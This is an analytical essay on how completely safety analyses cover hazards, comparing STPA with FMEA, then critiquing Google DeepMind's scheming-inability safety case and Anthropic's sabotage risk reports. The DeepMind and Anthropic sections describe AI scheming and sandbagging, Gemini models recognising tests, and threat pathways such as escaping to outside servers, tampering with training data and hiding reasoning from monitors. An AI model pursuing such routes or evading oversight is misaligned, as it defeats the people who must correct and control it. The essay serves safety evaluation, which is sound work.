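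Their report also summarises earlier trials, one of which had a stronger design. In that trial, which Thomas described in 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the same cooling system without knowing about its later accidents. Only the STPA results included the design flaws behind those accidents. The summary omits how many hazards each team found and how long it worked, so readers can't tell whether the other teams had the same chance to find those flaws.

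In a 2017 trial by Johnson, one team analyzed a drone's collision avoidance with STPA and another used functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method for identifying how each function could fail. The second team found nothing in five of the nine categories of unsafe coordination, and those five held about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four categories, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If both percentages refer to the same set, the team covered about a quarter of it (0.55 × 0.45). The trial judged completeness largely against the STPA results, so it could show what functional hazard analysis missed but hardly anything that STPA missed.

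Sulaman and colleagues noticed a related problem in the older literature, where the people who compared STPA with bottom-up methods had often helped to develop STPA. Their results aren't necessarily wrong, but the most skilled STPA analysts tend to appear on one side of the comparison, and skill seems to matter a great deal. Google's instructors found it very hard to teach the company's staff to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. The Stuttgart students had two hours of training per method, so their results may understate what experienced analysts could do with STPA.

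Differences in skill may also explain why the evidence on speed is mixed. The students were slowest with STPA, while Sulaman and Beer took about equally long with each method. Thomas and Van Houdt cite the defence company L3Harris, which reported identifying hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques.

### Google's pilot

Mylius argues that STPA needs only modest resources, citing the five-month pilot in which two Google engineers found defects that, according to Google, had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how the company's reliability engineers have since adopted the wider framework that STPA belongs to.

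The pilot shows that STPA can be worth the effort, but not that it is better than another method, because no comparable pair of engineers spent the same five months on the same service with FMEA. Such a pair might have found the defects behind only two of the four incidents, or behind all four and a fifth. Some of the benefit may also come simply from giving two capable people time to look for problems. And unlike the aviation specialists, the engineers may have known roughly where to look, because the incidents had already happened.

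### Estimating what every search missed

A claim to cover every hazard includes the hazards that no method found, and the trials don't count those. Suppose several methods together find 23 hazards, and one of the methods finds 20 of them. That method has found 87% of the known hazards, but if the system has 50 hazards, it has found only 40% of the total.

The overlap between two lists gives one estimate of that total, as in the earlier example of two searches for reactor accidents. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards and team B, working separately, finds 15, of which 12 are also on A's list. Team A has then found 12 of B's 15 hazards, or 80%. If B's hazards are a fair sample of all the hazards in the system, A has found about 80% of those as well. Its 20 hazards are therefore about 80% of the total, which comes to 25. With n_A and n_B for the lengths of the lists and m for the number in common,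 the estimate is

N ≈ n_A × n_B / m = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 distinct hazards, so about two remain. The same algebra gives the remaining number directly:

(n_A − m) × (n_B − m) / m = 8 × 3 / 12 = 2

The estimate therefore depends on how much each team found alone. The estimate is zero if one list contains everything in the other, however short both lists are. Sulaman and colleagues describe a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft in which the STPA results included every cause from the earlier fault trees and FMEA, plus others. By this formula, the STPA list would be complete, although the comparison gives no reason to think it is.

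For the car's collision avoidance system, the estimate is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards, six more than the 30 the analysts found. The estimate depends on how one matches the lists. Merging the two pairs of FMEA entries that each correspond to a single STPA entry reduces Beer's list to 19 and the overlap to 11. This raises the estimate to 38, eight more than the analysts found.

The error is larger when both teams have the same blind spots. Suppose the system has 50 hazards, but teams A and B cannot see 25 of them, perhaps because both work from a diagram that leaves out the managers who can overrule the security staff. Team A finds 80% of the visible hazards and team B independently finds 60%. That gives 20 hazards for A, 15 for B and, on average, 0.8 × 0.6 × 25 = 12 in common. These numbers are the same as in the first example, so the teams again estimate a total of 25 hazards and conclude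 that they missed two. They actually missed 27, and they cannot tell this from the counts.

The general rule covers partial blind spots too. Let p_A and p_B be the average chances that each team finds a hazard, and let c be the covariance of those chances across hazards, which is positive when the hazards that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. With long lists, the estimate comes out at about

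N / (1 + c / (p_A × p_B))

In the example, p_A is 0.4, p_B is 0.3 and c is 0.12, so the estimate is half the true total. The estimate is too high if c is negative, which happens when each team is good at finding what the other overlooks.

The estimate of 36 could be too high or too low. STPA and FMEA direct attention to different things, which pushes it up, but Sulaman and Beer relied on the same documents, which pushes it down. Neither of them classified any hazard as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input, yet it depends on a driver who may misread the warning or react wrongly. Both seem to have missed these hazards, which the overlap between their lists can't reveal.

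Teams at an AI company would probably have many blind spots in common, since they read the same threat models and talk to the same colleagues. Two runs of one language model, which some analysts now use to generate scenarios, might share even more. Shared blind spots can only lower the estimate of how many hazards were missed, so a high estimate would be a useful warning that the search is far from finished, but a low one would offer little reassurance. Even an accurate count would not put an upper limit on the remaining risk, since one missed hazard may carry more risk than all the listed ones together.

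Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own pilot, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model and compare the results with the hazards that current techniques have identified. He would judge the pilot by the new loss scenarios it produces, their severity and the cost, which would show what STPA adds. To estimate what both approaches miss, the company would also have to withhold its existing hazard list from the STPA team until the team had finished, then count the hazards on it that the team had missed.

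## Google DeepMind's scheming case: one condition for all threats

Analysts who search for threats can't count the ones they have all missed. A developer can try to avoid this problem by identifying something that every harmful pathway requires and showing that the system lacks it. If this necessary-condition argument works, nobody has to list the pathways. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such an argument for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

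### The argument

The argument depends on two capabilities. Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about its deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two branches. In the first, Phuong and colleagues claim that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. In the second, they claim that the model lacks at least one of these.

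Let S mean that the model has enough stealth, A that it has enough situational awareness, and H(p) that it causes severe harm by pathway p. The argument is then:

1. For every pathway p, H(p) → (S ∧ A)
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A
3. Therefore, for every pathway p, ¬H(p)

The argument is logically valid because a model that lacks either capability does not have both, so by the first premise no pathway is open to it. The developer also does not have to prove that the model is well aligned, since the conclusion is meant to hold for a misaligned model too.

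Phuong and colleagues support the claim about stealth with an analogy to employees. They argue that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. They cite expert opinion for the claim about situational awareness and support the second premise with tests of the model.

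### Why one condition could cover unlisted pathways

A developer who lists eight threats still has to show that the threats left off the list add little risk. If a condition is truly necessary, the developer doesn't have to estimate that remaining risk, because even a pathway nobody has thought of requires S and A. The Reactor Safety Study's claim that a very large release requires melted fuel worked the same way, and it held even in accidents the analysts had not foreseen.

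The reactor claim depends on physics, but how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it, so the condition changes whenever the oversight does. Phuong and colleagues present an inability argument, but the reviewers noticed that a case relying on human oversight is partly a control argument. Such a case needs evidence about the overseers as well as the model.

A less demanding condition is easier to defend as necessary, but a capable model is more likely to meet it. The reviewers identified one route to harm that strictly requires only agency, the capacity to act autonomously, and they expect all future models to have agency by design. If a developer chose agency as the condition, it would be very safe to claim that every threat requires it, but there would be no hope of showing that the model lacks it. With top human-level stealth as the condition, it is fairly easy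 to argue that a model lacks it but hard to show that every pathway to harm requires it.

Requiring two capabilities somewhat protects the second premise against test errors. Suppose the tests for stealth and situational awareness each have a 10% chance of wrongly showing that the model lacks the capability. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that deliberately underperforms could cause both at once. If there is a 5% chance of that, the chance that the second premise is false rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

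The first premise gets no such protection, because asking for two capabilities makes it easier to refute. A pathway that needs only one of them is enough. The reviewers argue that a model with stealth but no situational awareness might simply receive the relevant facts from its users, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could act openly if the people around it approved. They recommend showing that the model lacks both capabilities. The first premise could then be the weaker claim that severe harm requires at least one of them:

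H(p) → (S ∨ A)

This would answer both objections, but an error in any one test would then make the second premise wrong. With the same invented numbers and independent errors, the chance of such a mistake would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. It would also leave out any pathway that needs neither capability.

### What the tests measured

Phuong and colleagues used five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. To score well, the model must understand the checks and break rules where they are unlikely to catch it. In a typical awareness challenge, a configuration file limits how much text the model can produce at a time, and the model must notice the limit and change the file to finish its task.

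The reviewers judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak performance was moderate evidence that it lacked the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did about as well. It solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It improved on two awareness challenges but scored much lower than its predecessors on one stealth challenge.

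Google names four stealth challenges there but leaves out the fifth from the original set, which measured whether a model could sway people's decisions without their noticing. Models had succeeded at that 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers consider it more a test of persuasion than of stealth, which may be a reason to drop it. But "decision sabotage" is one of the three threats the case is about, and the omitted result is among the least reassuring.

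The eleven awareness challenges also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because nine of them require the model to realise that it cannot complete the task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. They also point out that a model may be aware of its situation and still fail such a test because it gives up early or uses its tools badly.

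Google's own transcripts support them on this. In an easier version of the output-limit challenge, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was probably facing a test of its ability to modify its environment. In another challenge, it reasoned about how tasks in "these environments" usually work. A model can evidently recognise that it is being tested and still fail most situational awareness tests. That recognition may not be enough for scheming, but it makes it hard to read the scores as showing that the model knows almost nothing about its circumstances.

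A model that recognises a test can also sandbag, or fail on purpose. The reviewers criticised the 2025 case for applying no safeguard against this. Google looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading transcripts, and found none. In one transcript from a stealth test, the model considered holding back but decided against it. These checks are an improvement, but reading transcripts works best when a model writes down its intentions.

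### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Then they used Assurance 2.0 to examine its scope, logic and evidence, and worked out their own pathways to severe harm. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter a developer's bias in the other direction, so their standpoint was not neutral.

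The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and found the case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses. Phuong and colleagues had already listed many of the reviewers' defeaters, such as the possibility that AI systems act too fast for human overseers or produce more code than people can check. The reviewers complained that the case left these doubts open without estimating the risk they carried or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

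Phuong and colleagues considered three threats behind the first premise: sabotage of code, sabotage of research and sabotage of decisions. The reviewers called these a useful starting point. Their main finding about coverage was that the case described the threats informally, followed no recognised method of hazard analysis and gave no argument that the list was complete.

A necessary-condition argument can cover threats nobody listed, but whether it does depends on how the developer supports the first premise, that all severe harm requires stealth and awareness. If some general fact establishes this, the developer doesn't need a list of threats. If the developer has examined three threats and found that each requires stealth and awareness, the premise holds for those three, and extending it to every pathway requires the usual additional claim that there are no others.

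Google's later wording fits the narrower reading. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google writes that models need the two capabilities to cause severe harm through the three threats it expects to be important. So the argument that seemed to make a list unnecessary depends on a list of three, and it doesn't cover the risk from any other pathway. The more general claim about human oversight could have covered that risk, but the reviewers found that Phuong and colleagues supported it with little more than a short analogy. According to the diagram of the case, "threat modelling and examples" would support this claim, but the reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples.

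The expert opinion about situational awareness is also weaker than it looks. One of the two works cited for it supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't specify a minimum level. The other also describes alignment failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit errors in how its trainers score it.

#### Two classes of pathway

In their own analysis, the reviewers identified two classes of pathway. In precursor pathways, a model now in use weakens the company's safety measures, which later benefits a more capable successor. This may happen because the first model is misaligned, or because staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand what they are supposed to oversee. In harm-materialisation pathways, a model causes severe harm directly, either by acting on its own aims or because someone mistakenly gave it too much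 access.

Several of these pathways need neither capability in full. Over-reliance can do damage even if the model is perfectly aligned, and for the cases that begin with a human mistake, the reviewers list stealth and awareness as helpful but not necessary. Precursor pathways also change the condition itself, because if a current model weakens oversight, a later model needs less stealth. Testing the later model against the old threshold would then give a false sense of safety, and the test would not reveal the problem.

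The system a model is deployed in can also supply some of what the model lacks. To show this, the reviewers divided the deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. In their view, Google DeepMind's tests examine only one of these, the language model. Google did give Gemini 3 Pro supporting software that helped it plan, so the model was not tested entirely on its own. But an agent that remembers earlier sessions may learn things about its situation that it could not learn from any single session.

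The reviewers brainstormed their pathways and worked out four in detail, so they have no completeness argument either. They don't need one, because Phuong and colleagues make a claim about every pathway, and a single counterexample would refute it. The reviewers do have to show that the counterexample is realistic, and for this they rely mostly on judgement. They rate their three examples of harm after a human mistake "moderately plausible" in the absence of further defences, and the plausibility of the deliberate precursor pathways as low to moderate but rising.

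### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers' two clearest cases of large losses without exceptional stealth are real events, which are more persuasive than brainstormed ones. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

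Phuong and colleagues had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the dollar threshold, so it is not a counterexample by the reviewers' own standard, though it illustrates how little time overseers may have. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' threshold but might not meet Google DeepMind's, since researchers there wrote elsewhere in 2025 that severe harms are incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide exactly where the line is.

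Both events were accidents, and nobody at either company was scheming. How much they matter depends on which claim they are used to test. In support of the first premise, Phuong and colleagues state that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." The CrowdStrike outage refutes a literal reading of this claim at the $1 billion threshold, because employees under ordinary oversight caused harm on that scale.

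The outage also counts against the case's headline claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, since a misaligned model can also make honest mistakes. The text of the case is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", but the reviewers understood the broader headline to be intentional. It rested on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, and an outage on this scale is direct evidence against that assumption.

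The accidents are only indirect evidence against the narrower claim about scheming. Reviewers see a change but not the intention behind it, so if a harmful update can pass ordinary checks by accident, an identical one could pass if somebody wrote it on purpose. That person would not need exceptional skill at concealment, and if caught could call it a mistake. But an accident doesn't show how hard it is to produce such an update deliberately. Companies release a huge number of updates, and very few do damage on this scale. A saboteur would have to know which error the checks would miss, or else try repeatedly and risk discovery each time. The outage therefore weakens the claim that a schemer needs top human-level stealth, but does little to weaken the claim that a schemer needs situational awareness.

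A third case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is more relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised positions. He acted deliberately and covertly, under the ordinary oversight of a large company, and the loss was well over the threshold. A defender of the premise could reply that he must have been one of the few people with top human-level stealth. That reply is hard to judge because Phuong and colleagues never define the term precisely. If anyone who escapes detection counts as having top human-level stealth, no example could refute the premise, but then a low score on a few stealth challenges wouldn't show that a model lacks such stealth.

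The accidents do establish that a model can cause severe harm without scheming. Suppose that one software change in ten million causes an outage of this size, and that AI agents at a large company make a million changes a year. The chance of at least one such outage in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

whatever the models' stealth and awareness. The rate is invented, but the risk grows with the amount of work people hand to AI, and no test of scheming would detect it. A developer may reasonably treat such accidents in a separate safety case. The headline of this one would then have to exclude them.

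### How Google has used the argument since

Before the review began, Phuong clarified what the headline claim meant, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers still could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. If it was research, some of their demands, such as a full record of hazards, are too strict.

Google has relied on the argument in at least one release assessment, however. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google thus used the necessary-condition argument to accept a worrying finding about behaviour, without having set explicit criteria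 for accepting risk in this area.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, changed the role of the two capabilities. They had belonged to an exploratory set of "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which Google considers severe harm possible without further safeguards. They now define a "tracked capability level", a new, lower category for significant risks. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. Those assessments may consider how the model tends to behave and how good the company's defences are, and they cover high-risk internal uses as well as public release.

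This use of the condition is more modest and more defensible. A model gets more scrutiny for misalignment if it has stealth and awareness than if it lacks them. The definition also refers to getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds less demanding than top human-level stealth, a threshold the reviewers had recommended lowering. However, Google requires a safety case only at critical levels, and the remaining critical levels in this part of the framework concern AI's ability to speed up or automate AI research. A model could therefore gain both stealth and awareness without Google requiring a safety case.

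Google's whole framework uses the same reasoning. Google sets each critical level by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It then treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to such harm. This conclusion is about the model's risk in general, although the analysis covers only the main foreseeable paths. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of risk, but an unforeseen path may not require any of the listed capabilities.

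By October 2026 the capability test was one part of a longer assessment. The loss-of-control chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about four pages on the tracked level and about ten on a broader assessment of the risk, with a section on its key assumptions. A separate alignment assessment follows, covering areas such as whether the model cheats at tasks or oversteps its instructions. The reviewers had noted at their first reading that the 2025 case addressed whether a model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.

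The condition was always going to need replacing, because the argument relies on AI systems lacking abilities that developers are working to create. Systems are more useful when they can plan, understand other minds and understand their own situation. Phuong and colleagues limited their conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions under which the case would expire, because a fixed period offers no protection if a model gains a capability early.

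### Repairing the argument for a robotics company

In August 2026 several people, including two of the reviewers, tried to build on Google DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues used it in a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. They chose scheming as the risk partly because they could use the existing case as a component, as a car maker might use a supplier's safety case for a braking system. They found that customers of frontier AI would benefit from such component cases but that developers do not provide them.

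The main repair in the RobotCorp case is to split harm from the coding agent into harm through the product's code and harm through any other pathway. Google DeepMind's argument has no category for a pathway that doesn't require stealth and awareness, so a reader can find the gap only by thinking of such a pathway. In the RobotCorp case, that pathway would fall under one of the two branches, though the second branch still needs its own argument.

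The split also lets Barrett and colleagues be specific about oversight. Google DeepMind's case refers to "default oversight" for an undefined internal deployment, which could mean one research laboratory or a company with about 185,000 employees. At RobotCorp, one can ask who checks the code before it goes into a robot. While developing this branch, Barrett and colleagues withdrew the oversight claim they had inherited and revised the defeaters attached to it.

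They also examined a claim about taking the agent out of service and raised three challenges to it, all about timing. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it. The agent's capabilities may grow during the period the claim is supposed to cover. Some of the agent's code may already be in products the company has shipped. This last challenge is the most awkward, because switching off the agent does nothing about a robot already working in a customer's factory.

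Barrett and colleagues limited the scenario to scheming, which excludes honest programming errors like CrowdStrike's. The branch about product code could cover many such errors with little change, since a check that stops a dangerous instruction from reaching a robot works whether the agent wrote the instruction by mistake or on purpose. RobotCorp would have to show that its checks reliably catch dangerous code. Its engineers can test this on their own robots without first determining what the agent knows or how well it can hide.

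## Anthropic's risk reports: a list of pathways and a term for the rest

Barrett and colleagues included a branch for harm through any other pathway in the case for their robotics company. Anthropic adopted a similar structure gradually, over a series of reports on its own models. In October 2025 it listed nine pathways and argued briefly that they were enough. By August 2026 it was including a separate term for pathways not on the list when it added up the risk.

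In its first report, a pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed the "sabotage risk" of Claude Opus 4. This is the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic excluded cases where people's harmful intentions play a central role, and concluded that the remaining risk was very low but not negligible. According to Bowman, the analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

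### From nine pathways to eight

Each pathway in the pilot leads to an intermediate outcome that makes a later catastrophe more likely. None of these outcomes causes mass deaths directly. This keeps the list short. A model that escaped its developer's control could go on to cause many different disasters, and a developer who prevents the escape does not have to list them all. Anthropic has changed the list in each report since:

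| Pathway | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that help future misaligned models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with future models' training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Yes | No | No | No |
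| Escape to outside servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic dropped the last two pathways from the list in April because its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) did not consider risks from outside use. That report was about Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small set of outside customers could use. The company restored both pathways in August. These changes are appropriate because the list describes a particular deployment.

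The removal of the leak pathway is harder to assess. In the pilot, Anthropic called leaks of sensitive information the least well mitigated pathway and the one most likely to lead to a significant incident, but also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for instance by half or more. A leak of company secrets would probably fall short of that, which may be why the report dropped the pathway. Mylius analysed much the same threat with STPA.

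Anthropic also changed what the list was supposed to cover. In February its description of the sabotage threat included innocent mistakes by a model when the stakes are high. In April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", and the August report excludes them too. If an AI agent accidentally released a faulty update, as people at CrowdStrike did, the harm could have counted as sabotage in February but not in April, although none of the listed pathways reflects this change. The accident would not count as an unlisted pathway either, because it is now outside the scope of the analysis. Under the April wording, unintended harm still clearly counts if it follows from a misaligned action.

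### "Sufficiently representative"

In the pilot, Anthropic described its nine pathways as "sufficiently representative" of the risks in scope, meaning that a strong case against each would provide reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. It expected the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of the nine intermediate outcomes, or through a similar one that the same mitigating factors would address. The February report repeats the argument almost word for word for eight pathways.

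The words about similar outcomes make the claim easier to defend but less informative. If the company's safeguards happen to stop an unlisted pathway, the list represents that pathway well enough. The unlisted pathways that matter are the ones the safeguards would not stop, and Anthropic says only that it expects these to carry little of the risk.

In a short section called "Other Pathways", Anthropic writes that misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe in many other ways, and that it does not believe the space of such risks is deeply understood. It declines to argue that its "limited taxonomy" is sufficient, and makes what it calls a narrower claim, that its evidence is enough to argue that any severe sabotage pathway has largely been dealt with. This claim relies less on the list, but it covers every severe pathway, including those nobody has named. Like a necessary-condition argument,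 it depends on facts about the model that hold whichever pathway the model takes.

The pilot offers three such facts about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

How much these facts help depends on what a pathway requires. Anthropic rated each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. Frequent misbehaviour requires a stable goal, which Opus 4 probably lacks, and very difficult steps require skill and the ability to conceal its actions, which it also lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the three facts offer much less protection against a simple action that a model has to take only once or twice.

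Leaks were the only one of the nine pathways that Anthropic rated low on both frequency and complexity. They were also one of three for which it named no moderate or strong protection besides the model's lack of motive and general monitoring. For the other six, it named a specific one, such as limits on how widely governments would use the model. Nobody has worked out specific protections for an unlisted pathway, so only the general ones would apply. The pilot's treatment of leaks is therefore the best guide to how well protected a simple, unlisted pathway would be, and Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard against leaks. Since February, no pathway on the list has been low on both measures.

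The specific protections also became weaker between the two reports. In the pilot, Anthropic rated its limited dependence on AI for safety research as a moderate protection against deliberately poor work. It estimated that such work would be unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment takes. In February, Anthropic rated the same protection as weak and changed "triple" to "quadruple". Two other pathways lost the only specific protection the pilot's summary had given them. The overall rating stayed at very low but not negligible. The case may still be sound, but it now depends more on general facts about the model, and a mistake about one of those facts would affect both listed and unlisted pathways.

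### What METR's reviews said about coverage

The research organisation METR examined the pilot before publication, including the unredacted report and some evidence that Anthropic did not make public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that low risk across the nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind that step as sufficient. It also agreed that each pathway contributed little expected risk.

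The reviewers had unusual access, so their agreement is real support for the list. Still, it is easier to agree that a list is good enough for Opus 4 than that it is complete. A weak model has few ways to cause a catastrophe, so the reviewers could reasonably accept the list without believing it would be enough for a much stronger model.

METR disagreed more about the general facts. The reviewers thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. They did not think Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered simple reasoning about misaligned goals, and they wanted the company to specify which tasks were complex enough for the claim to apply. They considered such hidden reasoning unlikely and did not think it created significant sabotage risk. But the possibility is a more serious objection to the claim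 about unlisted pathways, since there is little else to protect against a simple unlisted pathway.

Anthropic also changed the report in response to the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

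In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI automates research and development. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that this argument does not account for a substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic had in effect treated full automation as necessary for harm, and METR identified a pathway that does not require it. By August Anthropic was also reporting on acceleration, and said that its models had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

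### The August formula

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its misalignment section is about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that the company has no plans to release. The blogger thezvi goes through the section's argument one claim at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The argument starts with a definition of misalignment that does not depend on anyone noticing it. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Let R be the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations after all safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

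R = R_listed + R_unlisted + R_engineered

R_listed is the harm from naturally emerging misalignment through the eight pathways, and R_unlisted is the harm from such misalignment through any other pathway. R_engineered is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data. The three terms necessarily cover all harm from misalignment, because misalignment is either engineered or not, and a pathway is either on the list or not.

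The August report clearly improves on the pilot by giving missing pathways their own term and numbered claim, which a reviewer can challenge directly. Readers of the pilot had to infer what Anthropic believed about missing pathways from the phrase "sufficiently representative" and a short section near the end.

Anthropic then divides R_listed by type of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to have missed. For each type i, the harm is a product of three factors:

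R_listed = Σ Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

P is the probability that this type of misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The company argues that at least one factor is low in each row:

| Type of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
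| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Much of the table depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If they lack that ability, not seeing a kind of misbehaviour is good evidence that it is rare. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

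This shared dependence makes the multiplication risky. Take unknown, pervasive misalignment, and suppose there is a 95% chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, the misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it is false, the misalignment has a 10% chance of existing, and safeguards fail to prevent 90%. The average probability is then 1.45% and the average share not prevented is 14%, so a careless analyst would multiply them and get about 0.2%. The correct figure is

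0.95 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55%

which is more than two and a half times as high. The formula itself is correct as long as U refers to cases in which the misalignment exists. In this example, U is then about 38%. thezvi makes the same point without numbers in objecting to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has found it, the safeguards have already failed once, so they are less likely to prevent the harm. Anthropic goes some way towards accepting this, since it calls prevention only "somewhat likely" in that case.

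#### Deliberately engineered misalignment

Claim 8 is that R_engineered is low. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to create dangerous misalignment undetected, and that people capable of it would have little motive to cause a catastrophe. thezvi doubts the argument about motives, because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. They might, for instance, only want the model to favour one company's products.

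A sum of expected harms is at least as large as its largest term, so if R_engineered is low rather than very low, the total, R, cannot be very low. Anthropic did rate the total as low but, as thezvi points out, it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", which is hard to reconcile with Claim 8. The size of the inconsistency is unclear because the ratings have no agreed numerical limits.

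### Claim 7 and the missing test set

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that R_unlisted is low. Anthropic's case is essentially that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways were the main ones they found. The company argues that each pathway is either unlikely or one where people would detect the problem and prevent the harm. It then treats the eight as representative of the rest.

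thezvi finds the list useful but rejects the last step. Ruling out eight pathways does not rule out everything else, particularly when the company has thought explicitly about how to handle those eight. They would be informative about other pathways only if they were a "held out test set". In machine learning, this means examples that developers keep aside during training, because a model's performance on examples it has already seen is a poor guide to how well it will do on new ones. A company's safeguards against eight threats it has studied for a year should likewise look better than its safeguards against a ninth.

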